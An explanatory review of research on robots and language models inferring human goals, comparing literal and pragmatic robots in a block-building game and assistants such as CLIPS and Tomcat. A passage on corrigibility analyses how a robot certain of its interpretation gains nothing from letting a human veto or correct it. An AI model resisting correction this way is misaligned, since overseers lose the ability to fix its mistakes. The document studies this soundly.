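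Trained teachers can show whether a learning method works when the researchers know exactly what the teacher is doing. The bonus does work, at least with a teacher that closely resembles the learner and marks every guess. Trained teachers can't show how often people teach, or how people move when they aren't teaching. A more direct test of learning from oblivious humans would keep both learners, replace the naive teacher with recordings of people stacking blocks for their own purposes, and leave out the marking.

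## Block building with a wrong initial belief: when a literal robot cannot be corrected

The trained teachers told the learner after every demonstration whether it had guessed their goal. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed a building task without this feedback, in which the robot's next move completes the structure. If a literal robot starts out confident of the wrong goal, it builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. If the robot is pragmatic, the human can prevent this by choosing where to place a single block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac present this as a reply to Milli and Dragan's argument for the literal robot.

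The reply works for a human who signals, but simple arithmetic on the same task gives a less favourable result for a human who does not know the robot is uncertain. That result depends mostly on whether the robot's initial belief was good.

### Two shapes made of four blocks

The human and the robot take turns placing blocks, and she goes first. She wants one of two Tetris shapes. One is an L, three blocks high with the fourth at its side. The other, A, is two blocks high with two blocks at its side. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so each new block can go either on top or at the side. A correct placement earns the pair 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1.

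Her first block fits both shapes, so the robot learns nothing from it. The robot then adds a block. Both shapes have a block on top of the first one and a block beside it, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat the robot's choice as arbitrary and assume it builds upward.

Two blocks are now stacked, and two remain. The human places the third and the robot places the last. A needs both at the side, while the L needs one on top and one at the side, in either order.

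### The limit on literal inference

Let $b$ be the robot's starting belief that she wants A. A literal robot expects her to build as if she were alone. If she wants A, the side is the only good place for her block. If she wants the L, both places are equally good and she picks each half the time. When she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot\tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

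A starting belief of 50% rises to 67%, 20% rises to 33%, and 10% rises to 18%. These figures assume that the robot expects her to make no mistakes. If it expects some, its belief rises less.

The same formula applied in the example of the walk past the grass, but that robot could ask a question. The building robot has to place a block, and it chooses the one that suits the shape it considers more probable.

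The limit exceeds 1/2 only if $b$ is above 1/3. Suppose $b$ is below 1/3 and she wants A. She has only two possible moves. If she puts her block at the side, the robot still assigns the L a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top, only the L is still possible, so the robot puts the last block at the side and again completes an L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot "short-term incorrigible", meaning she cannot correct it in the time she has.

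They also prove a general version. Suppose that her goal has $k$ good moves, and that all of them are among the $m$ good moves for a rival goal. After she makes one of them, the literal robot's belief in her goal is at most

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

If $m$ and $k$ are equal, the belief doesn't change, as happened with the first block. If the rival has many more good moves, her choice of a shared move is stronger evidence for her goal. With ten good moves for the rival and one for her goal, the literal robot would come to favor her goal from any starting belief in it above 1/11. Two against one is therefore close to the worst case for a literal robot, though it is not an unusual case.

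### How the pragmatic robot gets past the limit

The pragmatic robot assumes that she chose where to put her block by predicting how a literal robot would respond to each placement. To see why this helps, suppose that $b$ = 0.2 and the imagined literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she places a block at the side, the literal robot assigns the L a probability of only 2/3, so it places its own block on top 66% of the time and at the side 34%. If she places a block on top, it is certain of the L and places its own at the side 88% of the time.

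For someone who wants the L, a block at the side earns 2 points if the robot replies correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 2 × 0.66, or 1.32. A block on top leaves the robot in less doubt and is worth 2 × 0.88, or 1.76, so she prefers the top. Someone who wants A prefers the side, which is worth 0.68 to her, compared with −0.24 for the top. The two placements are equally good for a person building an L alone, but a person who thinks about the robot's reply has a reason to choose between them. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of A, and its belief in A approaches 1 as it expects the human to be more reliable. It replies at the side and completes A, from any starting belief in A above zero.

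The argument depends on the imagined robot's slips. If it never slipped, it would always build an L, adding a top block after a side block and a side block after a top block. Either placement would then earn 2 points for someone who wanted the L and 0 for someone who wanted A. Neither person would have a reason to prefer one placement, and the code would disappear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that the signal might vanish without slips. They keep some noise in the imagined robot and let the human become perfectly rational, so that she acts on even a tiny advantage.

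A real person might not. With $b$ = 0.2 and the imagined robot's β at 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in A passes 1/2 after a side block if it expects her β to be at least about 2.7, which is a plausible degree of care. If the imagined robot's β is 10, the person who wants the L gains only about 1/400 of a point by choosing the top, and the pragmatic robot has to expect her β to exceed 500. At $b$ = 0.01, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in one of their plots, it has to expect a β of about 270 even with the imagined robot's β at 1. (These thresholds are arithmetic from their formulas.) So the more firmly the robot believes in the wrong shape, the more precise it must assume she is before she can correct it.

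Laidlaw and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people are so precise, at least in a bigger task. In 2025 they compared several models of how people build houses in Minecraft. After three minutes, two models trained only to earn reward had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. These two models were also much worse at predicting people's next actions than models trained on recordings of people. People may come closer to the ideal here, because four blocks are far easier to plan than a house, but few would notice 1/400 of a point.

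### When one move is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. Each goal must have at least one best signalling move, and no two goals may share one. The pair must also still be able to do as well after signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They prove that when both conditions hold, the human's signalling and the robot's reading of it are an optimal equilibrium for the whole game, and the robot doesn't need to reason about further layers of players.

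The block-building task satisfies both conditions. Either placement can begin a perfect L, so a person who wants an L loses nothing if the side placement is reserved for A.

The method is also fast. For each goal, it checks every combination of a human move and a robot reply, eight in total for the two shapes. If the conditions hold, it returns a list of which moves signal which goal. It doesn't need to plan over every possible belief, as in ChefWorld, because one human move is enough to identify the goal.

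Games that don't meet the conditions are easy to find. The office-supplies example doesn't meet them, because the human has to give up some reward to send a signal. The first condition also limits the number of goals, since each goal needs its own move. With two possible placements, the human can signal two shapes but not three. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games in which one move fits several goals.

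The number of possible goals can grow quickly. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), one person in each pair had a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other could move a block or pass. In one position, moving a blue block straight into room C and uncovering another blue block both bring the goal one move closer. The first is the clearer signal, but it still fits six of the goals, while the second fits twelve.

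Across 80 pairs, the useful first moves that people made ruled out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have (p = 0.002). This suggests that people who know their partner is uncertain tend to choose informative moves. But every player had a partner, so the experiment can't show how much of this was deliberate, since someone working alone might also begin with the blue block that is free to move.

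Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated their results without human players, by plotting the two robots' computed beliefs for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human reliability. The literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1+b), while the pragmatic robot's keeps rising toward 1. The plots agree with the proofs, but they don't include a human who builds without thinking about the robot.

### What happens with an oblivious human

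Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives people more control over the outcome. This is correct as a claim about control. When $b$ is below 1/3, building with the literal robot always ends in an L. With the pragmatic robot, it ends in A if the human places her block at the side and in an L if she places it on top, whether or not she knows anything about the robot.

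But an oblivious human doesn't know that the placement of her block determines the shape. If she wants A, she puts it at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds A. If she wants the L, she still puts it at the side half the time, and the robot wrongly builds A. The pragmatic robot therefore fails with probability $(1-b)/2$. The literal robot fails only when she wants A, which happens with probability $b$.

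Suppose $b$ = 0.2 and, of 100 oblivious people, 20 want A and 80 want the L. The literal robot fails all 20 who want A. The pragmatic robot helps those 20 but fails 40 of the 80 who want the L. If all 100 people signal instead, the literal robot still fails 20 and the pragmatic robot fails none.

The table extends this to other starting beliefs. The last column applies the break-even formula from the tile experiment, which here simplifies to $(1-3b)/(1-b)$. The figures are simple arithmetic from the rules of the task, not results from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. They assume that people want A exactly as often as the robot expects, that the pragmatic robot treats a side block as proof of A, and that nobody can change anything after the last block.

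| Starting belief in A | Oblivious human, literal robot fails | Oblivious human, pragmatic robot fails | Pedagogic human, literal robot fails | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot fails | Share of people who must signal for the pragmatic robot to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 49.5% | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 30% | 0% | 14% |
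| 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | No difference |

When $b$ is above 1/3, the two robots make the same moves, because a side block is then enough to persuade the literal robot too. Below 1/3, the pragmatic robot's advantage with people who signal is never more than $b$, since only those who want A benefit. Its disadvantage with oblivious people grows as $b$ falls. At $b = 0.01$, a designer who chose the pragmatic robot would risk building the wrong shape for nearly half of oblivious people in order to help at most one in a hundred of those who signal.

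Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that pragmatic robots reduce the overconfidence of literal ones, but with oblivious people the pragmatic robot is the overconfident one. At $b$ = 0.2, 60 of the 100 people put a block at the side, and 20 of those 60 want A. The literal robot correctly gives A a probability of 1/3, while the pragmatic robot is certain of A and is wrong two times in three.

The even split between top and side is also an assumption, and people's habits could change the result. People building an L might usually finish the column before adding the foot. If only one in four put the side block first, then at $b$ = 0.2 the pragmatic robot would fail 20% of oblivious people, the same as the literal robot. If most people started with the foot, the pragmatic robot would do worse than the table shows.

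### If the starting belief is wrong

The comparison in the table puts the pragmatic robot at a disadvantage because it is based on the assumption that the robot's starting belief is accurate on average. Designers who worry about correction are usually worried that this assumption is false.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in A, but half of the people it meets want A. The literal robot still builds an L every time, so it fails half of them. The pragmatic robot fails only the oblivious people who want an L and start at the side, who make up a quarter of the total. It does better even though it wrongly assumes that people are signalling. The pragmatic robot has this advantage whenever more than a third of people want A and the robot's starting belief in A is below a third.

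This doesn't contradict the ranking Milli and Dragan proved, because a literal robot that is badly wrong about how often people want each goal is no longer the best partner for an oblivious human.

The pragmatic robot in its limiting form ignores its starting belief. It takes a side block to mean A whether it initially gave A a 30% chance or a 1% chance. This protects people from a bad starting belief, but it also makes the robot discard a good one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply is therefore strongest for a robot whose expectations come from an unreliable source, such as data on different users. A robot that has helped the same household build an L 99 times out of 100 has good reason to keep expecting an L despite one side block.

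### The robot's own first block

The literal robot's failure also depends on its first move, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat as arbitrary. They note that the problem's structure is symmetrical if the robot puts its first block at the side instead of on top, but they don't discuss what this means for a robot that leans toward the L.

After that opening, A needs one block on top and one at the side, while the L needs both on top and so is now the shape with only one good move. If the human puts her block at the side, it can't be part of an L, so even a literal robot becomes certain of A and completes it by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, a literal robot that started at $b$ = 0.2 is 89% sure of the L. It also puts the last block on top, which completes an L.

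The robot makes the same last move in both cases, and the person's block determines the shape. A person who wants A can get it from a literal robot by building at the side. Neither robot fails with people who signal. With oblivious people, both robots fail only when the person wants A and happens to put the block on top, which at $b$ = 0.2 is 10% of everyone. After the other opening, the literal robot fails 20% of the time and the pragmatic robot 40%.

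When the literal robot's starting belief in A is below 1/3, it can make sure the human can still correct it by placing its own first block at the side. If it leans toward A instead, it can build upward. Either way, the shape it thinks less likely can still be built, so the human has a move that can only mean that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's planning method doesn't search for such moves. It assumes that all doubt about the goal will be gone after the current turn, and under that assumption the two openings are equally good. They borrow the idea from a well-known shortcut for planning under uncertainty. The shortcut's weakness is that it assigns no value to making the next turn more informative, because it assumes everything will be known by then. The general limit on literal inference still holds, and in other games the robot may have no opening that avoids it, but the block game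 is a weaker example of that limit than it first appears.

### Passing, asking and undoing

The task also forces the robot to act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider only the two placements, though they mention that a robot confused by a very strange move would normally choose not to act. If the literal robot could pass when in doubt, the human would place the last block herself and get the shape she wanted a turn later.

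In Kumar and Steyvers's block game, human helpers passed on more than 40% of their first moves and nearly a quarter of all moves. They passed less often as the game went on, presumably because they had seen enough to guess the goal.

The literal robot could also ask a question. At $b$ = 0.2, after seeing a side block, it has a 1/3 chance of losing 2 points, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is less than about 0.67 points. It would question 60% of oblivious people and 20% of people who signal, and would then build the right shape for everybody. The pragmatic robot is certain after seeing the same block and has no reason to ask, so it would still build the wrong shape for 40% of oblivious people.

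This affects what we can conclude when a robot is called "corrigible". Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, her undergraduate thesis on the same result, describes the pragmatic robot as "corrigible by design". In both works this means that a person can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Other work on assistance games usually uses the word to mean that the robot lets the human switch it off. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains the standard argument for why a robot would allow this. The robot proposes an action, and the human can either allow it or shut the robot down. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good and trusts the human to know, it does better by giving her the choice, because she will stop it only when that is better than letting it act.

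That argument applies only if the robot is uncertain. If it already knows the value of its action, it gains nothing by letting her decide, and if consulting her has any drawback, it has a reason not to. The same post gives the example of an AI so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that her asking for chocolate doesn't change its mind. After a side block, the literal robot with a belief of 1/3 would gain from letting the human veto its next move, but the pragmatic robot, certain of A, would not. She can correct what the pragmatic robot believed before she moved, but it is much harder for her to correct how it interpreted her move.

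In a longer task, she could also undo a mistake, as people did in Minecraft by breaking a misplaced block. A literal robot that had wrongly built on top could infer from her removing the block that she wanted A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define the pragmatic robot so that it treats the goal as known once she has signalled. If it builds A for an oblivious person who wanted an L and she removes a block, its belief is undefined, like that of the pragmatic robot that saw the bread in the recipe game. Allowing for some human error would again fix this, but if the pragmatic robot allows for enough error, it stops treating the side block as a signal and builds the same L as the literal robot.

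## Ambiguous spoken requests: combining what the human says with what she does

In the block-building task, the human could communicate only by choosing where to put a block. Most people who want help also say what they want, but their requests are often ambiguous. "Can you pass me the red key?" doesn't specify which key if there are three red ones in the room. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that interprets such requests by combining the speaker's words with her movements. In tests, CLIPS chose the right way to help far more often than assistants that interpreted her words literally or used only her movements.

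CLIPS is pragmatic in a weaker sense than the robots in the earlier experiments. It assumes that the human's words describe part of a plan, but not that she chose them with the assistant's beliefs in mind. It therefore works fairly well when a speaker leaves out details because she thinks the assistant already knows them.

### From a request to an action

One of the two test settings is Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle. The human wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. The human makes a few moves and then gives a single instruction.

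CLIPS starts by treating all four gems as equally likely. For each gem, it works out a joint plan for the human and the assistant. It assumes that the human has such a plan in mind, follows her part and expects the assistant to follow the rest. It also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational.

Next, CLIPS estimates how likely she would be to say what she said under each plan she might have. It assumes that she looks at the next few actions in her plan, picks out those worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and mentions up to three of them at random. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express those actions in the words the assistant heard. The language model is used only for this estimate, not to infer the goal or decide what to do. For this puzzle, Tan and colleagues used one with only 6.7 billion parameters.

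Bayes' rule combines her words with her moves:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{words, moves}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

Here $g$ is the gem, π is the joint plan, $s_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$, $u_t$ is what she says (if anything) and $a^H_t$ is her move. The product excludes the assistant's own moves because, if the assistant treated its own standing still as part of her plan, it would conclude that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

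Finally, CLIPS takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the plans the human might have. In one test problem, she asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem than to the green one, but it unlocks the door that leads to both. Tan and colleagues also tested an assistant that picked one gem at random, in proportion to the probability it assigned to each, and planned for that gem alone. This assistant unlocked the other door 66% of the time, which could leave the green gem out of reach.

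### Two red keys and a walk to the left

A small puzzle with invented numbers shows how to interpret the human's words and moves together. Three gems are equally likely at first to be the human's goal. The first is on the right, behind a red door, and the nearest key for it is the red key on the right. The second is on the left, also behind a red door, with another red key nearby. The third is further left, behind a red door and then a blue one, so the human needs the left red key and a blue key to reach it. She takes two steps to the left and says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

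Her words fit both red keys equally well. If she wants the near left gem or the right gem, she can only ask for a red key. If she wants the far left gem, she could ask for the red key, the blue key or both, so she asks for just the red one a third of the time. Suppose people step toward their gem 80% of the time.

| Gem | Keys she needs | Probability of her words | Probability of her two steps | Belief afterwards |
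|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | Left red | 1 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Far left | Left red and blue | 1/3 | 0.64 | 24% |
| Right | Right red | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |

Her words alone would give the near left gem and the right gem a probability of 43% each, and her steps alone would give the two left gems 48% each. The near left gem is clearly the most likely only when her words and steps are combined.

The assistant can be even surer about the key than about the gem, because the left red key is the correct one for either gem on the left, and there is a 96% chance that the human wants one of those two. Similarly, in one test problem, the human asks for a yellow key while on her way to a red one. She could still want any of three gems on the left, and CLIPS fetches the yellow key on the left without knowing which.

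### A speaker who describes a plan

Tan and colleagues fix a model of the human in advance instead of solving for an equilibrium like the one in ChefWorld. Such an equilibrium is too hard to compute in general, and they cite Milli and Dragan for the concern that people may not be as strategic as it requires.

CLIPS models the human as someone who doesn't think about what the assistant believes. Her moves follow the joint plan as if the assistant knew it too. She speaks to convey her plan and keeps her sentences short because longer ones take more effort. But which parts she mentions is random and doesn't depend on what the assistant is likely to get wrong.

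CLIPS therefore interprets moves much as a literal robot does. Its model fits an oblivious human well if she thinks the robot knows the plan, and less well if she ignores the robot. CLIPS infers nothing from her silence, because it assumes she is equally likely to speak no matter which gem she wants. The pragmatic robot in ChefWorld, by contrast, could mistake an oblivious human's wait for a signal.

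What the human leaves out of a request only mildly affects CLIPS's belief. In the small puzzle, CLIPS gives the far left gem a probability of 24%. If going back for the blue key later would take 10 steps, CLIPS therefore fetches it straight away only when doing so takes fewer than 2.4 extra steps.

Now suppose that people who want the far left gem never mention the blue key, because they think the assistant knows about the second door. Then 48% of the people who walk and speak this way want the far left gem, and the assistant should fetch the blue key if it takes fewer than 4.8 extra steps. CLIPS underestimates how often these people need the blue key, but it doesn't rule out that they need it. An assistant that expected people to mention every key they needed would give the far left gem a probability of 0 and never fetch the blue key.

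This tolerance helped in the tests. In one problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The assistants that followed instructions literally did not bring both keys, but CLIPS did, because it inferred which gem she wanted and the plan for reaching that gem requires two keys.

CLIPS can fill in what a request leaves out only if the human's plan or movements determine it. In a problem from VirtualHome, a simulated household that was the other test setting, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". CLIPS can infer that she wants three of each. If she asked before putting out any plates, her request would fit a table for two, three or four equally well. She might leave out the number because she thinks the assistant remembers how many guests are coming, but CLIPS has no record of that number. It also cannot ask her, and Tan and colleagues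 leave clarifying questions to future work. *Build What I Mean* gives language models the choice between inferring and asking.

### What words and moves each contribute

Tan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 for VirtualHome, where the goals include setting a table, gathering ingredients and serving drinks. A program played the human in both environments. They compared CLIPS with two other versions of it, one that used only the human's words and one that used only her actions.

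They also tested assistants that carried out the request literally and left the rest to the human. In the puzzle, one picked the matching object that took the least effort to use, and the other picked a matching object at random. These assistants are not literal robots in the sense used so far, because they ignore her goal. The comparison therefore can't show how much a pragmatic robot gains with an aware human or loses with an oblivious one.

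GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, received the rules and the final picture of each puzzle. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that the assistant made.

| Setting | Assistant | Belief in the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys & Gems | CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
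| | Words only | 55% | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| | Moves only | 31% | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| | Literal, cheapest object | – | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| | Literal, random object | – | 58% | 47% | 1.54 |
| | GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 37% | – |
| | Human raters | 67% | 83% | 85% | – |
| VirtualHome | CLIPS | 63% | 87% | 100% | 1.00 |
| | Words only | 37% | 59% | 96% | 1.33 |
| | Moves only | 25% | 61% | 84% | 1.30 |
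| | Literal | – | 64% | 70% | 1.48 |

In the puzzle, much of the improvement over literal instruction following seems to come from considering the plan behind the words. Like the literal assistants, the words-only assistant ignored the human's moves, but its recall was 83%, compared with 54% for the better literal assistant. Adding her moves raised recall to 97%. In VirtualHome, her moves mainly improved precision, from 59% to 87%, probably because they often showed how many of each item she needed.

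The moves-only assistant looks worse in this table than it would in practice, because all the assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the human had spoken. When Tan and colleagues let the assistants keep watching her, the moves-only assistant's recall in the puzzle rose from 40% to 90%, and its plans were only 15% longer than CLIPS's. In VirtualHome, its plans were slightly shorter on average than CLIPS's, because CLIPS got stuck with the simulated human in one problem. Much of the value of a request is therefore that it comes early, since an assistant that can wait can learn a lot of the same information by watching.

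One hundred people recruited online each judged 15 of the puzzles. CLIPS's estimates about the gem had a correlation of 0.93 with their average answers, and its choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96. A typical rater's correlations were 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS was closer to the average answers than most individual raters were. GPT-4V's correlations were only 0.10 and 0.11. It made up labels for keys and missed which doors blocked which gems, though its reasoning about what keys are for was sound. These are perception errors in a model that is now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

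In one puzzle, the human took a poor route to the gem she wanted, so CLIPS inferred the wrong gem and confidently did the wrong thing. Real people may take poor routes more often than the simulated human did. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, based on exchanges from exploratory studies. The results show that CLIPS can use informative context, but not how often context is informative when real people leave something out.

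### Tomcat: a language model on its own

CLIPS uses a language model only to score sentences and leaves the other steps to a planner and Bayes' rule. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) uses a language model for the whole task. Its agent, Tomcat, receives a Doors, Keys & Gems puzzle as text, along with the human's moves and her instruction. It outputs its guess at which gem she wants and a list of actions for both of them. Because the text gives the position of every key and door, Tomcat doesn't have to find them in a picture as GPT-4V did.

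Saad and colleagues' task, Instruction Inference, has 20 scenarios on 16 grids adapted from Tan and colleagues. Eight of the instructions are clear, and six are incomplete because they leave out something the assistant needs to know. The other six are ambiguous, such as a request to unlock "the blue door there" when there are two blue doors. The categories come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Saad and colleagues left out false and irrelevant instructions because they are less typical of people working together.

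Three language models were each tested with two prompts. The short prompt explained the rules and the solutions to two puzzles. The long prompt had seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and extra rules telling the model to infer the gem from the human's movements as well as her words. For comparison, 52 science and engineering students played the assistant in ten scenarios each, with the same information as the short prompt.

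| Assistant | Prompt | Right gem | Optimal actions | Optimal plan for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Short | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Long | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Short | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Short | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Long | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Students | As short | 80% | 86% | 71% |

With the long prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as people, as Saad and colleagues conclude, but that prompt gave the models seven examples and the students had only two. With the same information as the students, GPT-4o was 30 points worse at identifying the gem and DeepSeek-R1 20 points worse, though the second difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The study is also small. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 of 20 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. All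 three models are now old, so the scores are best taken as a record of what language models could do at the time.

The students did worst on the scenario in which the human says "Can you go get the red key?" while walking toward a blue key. There are two red keys, one within reach and one behind a blue door. She plans to use the blue key on a door herself, so the assistant should bring her the red key it can reach. Only 56% of the students who saw this scenario identified the right gem. Some chose the red key behind the door, and others considered only gems behind a single red door. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both answered correctly with the long prompt.

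A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a clear request as ambiguous. Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. With the short prompt, GPT-4o labelled all 20 unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the long prompt, it mislabelled five of those eight (both counts are calculated from the precision and recall that Saad and colleagues report). The errors with the long prompt did little visible harm, since GPT-4o usually found the right gem anyway. Such errors could matter more for an assistant that asked a question or fetched extra items whenever it judged an instruction unclear.

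Both prompts warned the models that instructions might be ambiguous or lack detail. Tomcat therefore shows that a language model can often resolve an unclear instruction when warned to expect one, but not whether it would detect the problem without the warning. As in CLIPS, the speaker was simulated, and the task does not distinguish a speaker who knows the assistant is uncertain from one who thinks it already knows which gem she wants.

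### Faster inference, with the same need for a model of the human

CLIPS is hard to scale up because it considers every possible goal and every command that might lie behind an instruction. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) list it among earlier methods that rely on strong assumptions about human behaviour, need a lot of computation, or both. They trained a small vision-language model to infer goals from actions alone. During training, the model proposes several goals, each with a probability, and earns a higher reward if those goals make the person's observed actions likely, so it learns without being told the true goals. After training, it can infer a goal in a single pass, without searching through the possibilities.

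In tests, language models without this training were not accurate enough, and methods that reasoned explicitly about goals were more accurate but slow. The trained model did better than both. However, the approach still needs a separate estimate of how likely the person's actions are under each goal. A planner provided this estimate in the grid world, and another language model provided it in the simulated household. If the estimate is wrong about how people behave, the trained model will probably learn the same mistake.

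*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model as this judge while the robot works. The human and the robot see a construction from different sides, and the robot doesn't know what it should look like from hers. For each target she might have, the language model predicts what she would do and compares this with what she has done. The robot revises its belief about her target as she places or removes blocks, confirms something or sends a message. No one has to write a rule for how she chooses her actions or words, but without one it is harder to tell whether the predictions are based on her trying to inform the robot or just building.

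## Build What I Mean: language models with a reliable and an unreliable speaker

CLIPS could not ask the human questions, and it used the same model for every human. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models ask questions and adapt to different speakers, using a benchmark called *Build What I Mean*. The language model builds block structures for two speakers. One leaves out a block's colour or number only when the context supplies it. The other also leaves it out when the context points to the wrong answer. The language model can fill in the missing detail itself or ask for it, which loses a few points.

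The best policy is to trust the first speaker and question the second. None of the three models tested did this, although two gave clearly lower confidence ratings with the second speaker in a companion experiment.

### Pia and Lisa

Suppose a speaker asks for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack to its right, without saying how tall the yellow stack should be. Most people would make it three blocks high, assuming that whatever she leaves out stays the same from the previous step.

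The first speaker, "Pragmatic Pia", leaves out a height or a colour only when this principle gives the right answer. The second, "Literal Lisa", is less careful, so her yellow stack may be one block taller or shorter than the red one, and a colour she leaves out may be any of the other four.

Filling in the height is the pragmatic reading, which suits Pia. The literal reading, which suits Lisa, leaves the height open, so the builder has to ask or guess. Lisa is literal only in the sense that the builder can't rely on anything beyond her words. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024), by contrast, "literal" means explicit, and simulated learners did better with more explicit, literal language whatever their own level of reasoning.

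One reasonable interpretation is that Lisa is an oblivious human, though Bila and colleagues don't describe her that way. She knows what the finished structure looks like and talks as if the builder could see it too. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, a dissertation that reports the same task with human builders, Mayn (2026) suggests thinking of her as inattentive. An inattentive speaker who knows that the builder can't see the target can leave the same gaps in her instructions as a speaker who doesn't know.

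The likeness isn't exact, because Lisa answers every question correctly, whereas someone who thought the builder already knew might not expect questions at all. How often her omissions mislead the builder is also a design choice. In an early version of Mayn's experiment, the context misled the builder every time Lisa left something out, and some participants decided she was being uncooperative. Mayn therefore let the context give the right answer a third of the time.

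Each speaker gives 20 instructions in a row. Eight are complete, six leave out a colour and six leave out a number. The builder gets feedback after each structure, and the model can see the whole conversation, so it has the evidence to tell the speakers apart. The contextual inference is right in all 12 underspecified cases with Pia and in 4 of 12 with Lisa.

### When to infer and when to ask

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5 points. Let $p$ be the probability that the contextual inference is right. For a builder that makes no other mistakes, the two choices are worth on average

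$$\text{infer: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 5 = 5$$

Asking is therefore better when $p$ is below 75%. The builder should infer what Pia means, since $p$ is 100% for her, and ask Lisa, since $p$ is 33% for her. The table adds up the points for the 24 underspecified instructions. Its figures and the other calculations from the scoring rules below are simple arithmetic, not results from Bila and colleagues.

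| Policy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always infer | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Infer with Pia, ask Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

The score of 180 is for a builder that knows from the start which speaker is reliable. A builder that doesn't know could trust each speaker until it makes a wrong inference from her instructions, then ask her about every gap. If Lisa's misleading instructions come in random order, this builder would lose only about 13 points on average and end up with 167.

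If the builder can't tell the speakers apart and half of them are like Lisa, asking everyone works better than inferring what everyone means. Compared with asking, inferring loses 100 points with Lisa and gains 60 with Pia. By the break-even formula used for the tile experiment, inferring with everyone is better only if more than 62.5% of speakers are like Pia.

That comparison depends on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty were 7 points instead of 5, inferring what both speakers mean would be slightly better than asking both. Asking only Lisa is the best of the three policies at any penalty between 0 and about 13 points. Bila and colleagues added the penalty after a pilot without one, in which the models asked about almost every underspecified instruction.

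### Less confidence in Lisa

In the first experiment, the models couldn't ask questions. Each of the three models went through 30 sessions with both speakers, building each structure and rating its certainty from 1 to 4. When the instructions were complete, all three built more than 95% of the structures correctly and gave average ratings above 3.85 with either speaker. The speaker made a difference only when the instructions were incomplete.

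| Model | Rating with Pia | Rating with Lisa | Followed the context with Pia | Followed the context with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 2.75 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.92 | 2.62 | 88.8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 92.4% | 92.4% |

(The ratings are for underspecified instructions and follow from the regression that Bila and colleagues report.)

GPT-5.1's confidence fell as it gained experience with Lisa and was high again with Pia, much as people's did. Gemini also became less confident with Lisa and guessed more, but if Lisa came first, its trust never fully recovered when Pia took over. Claude's confidence ratings barely changed.

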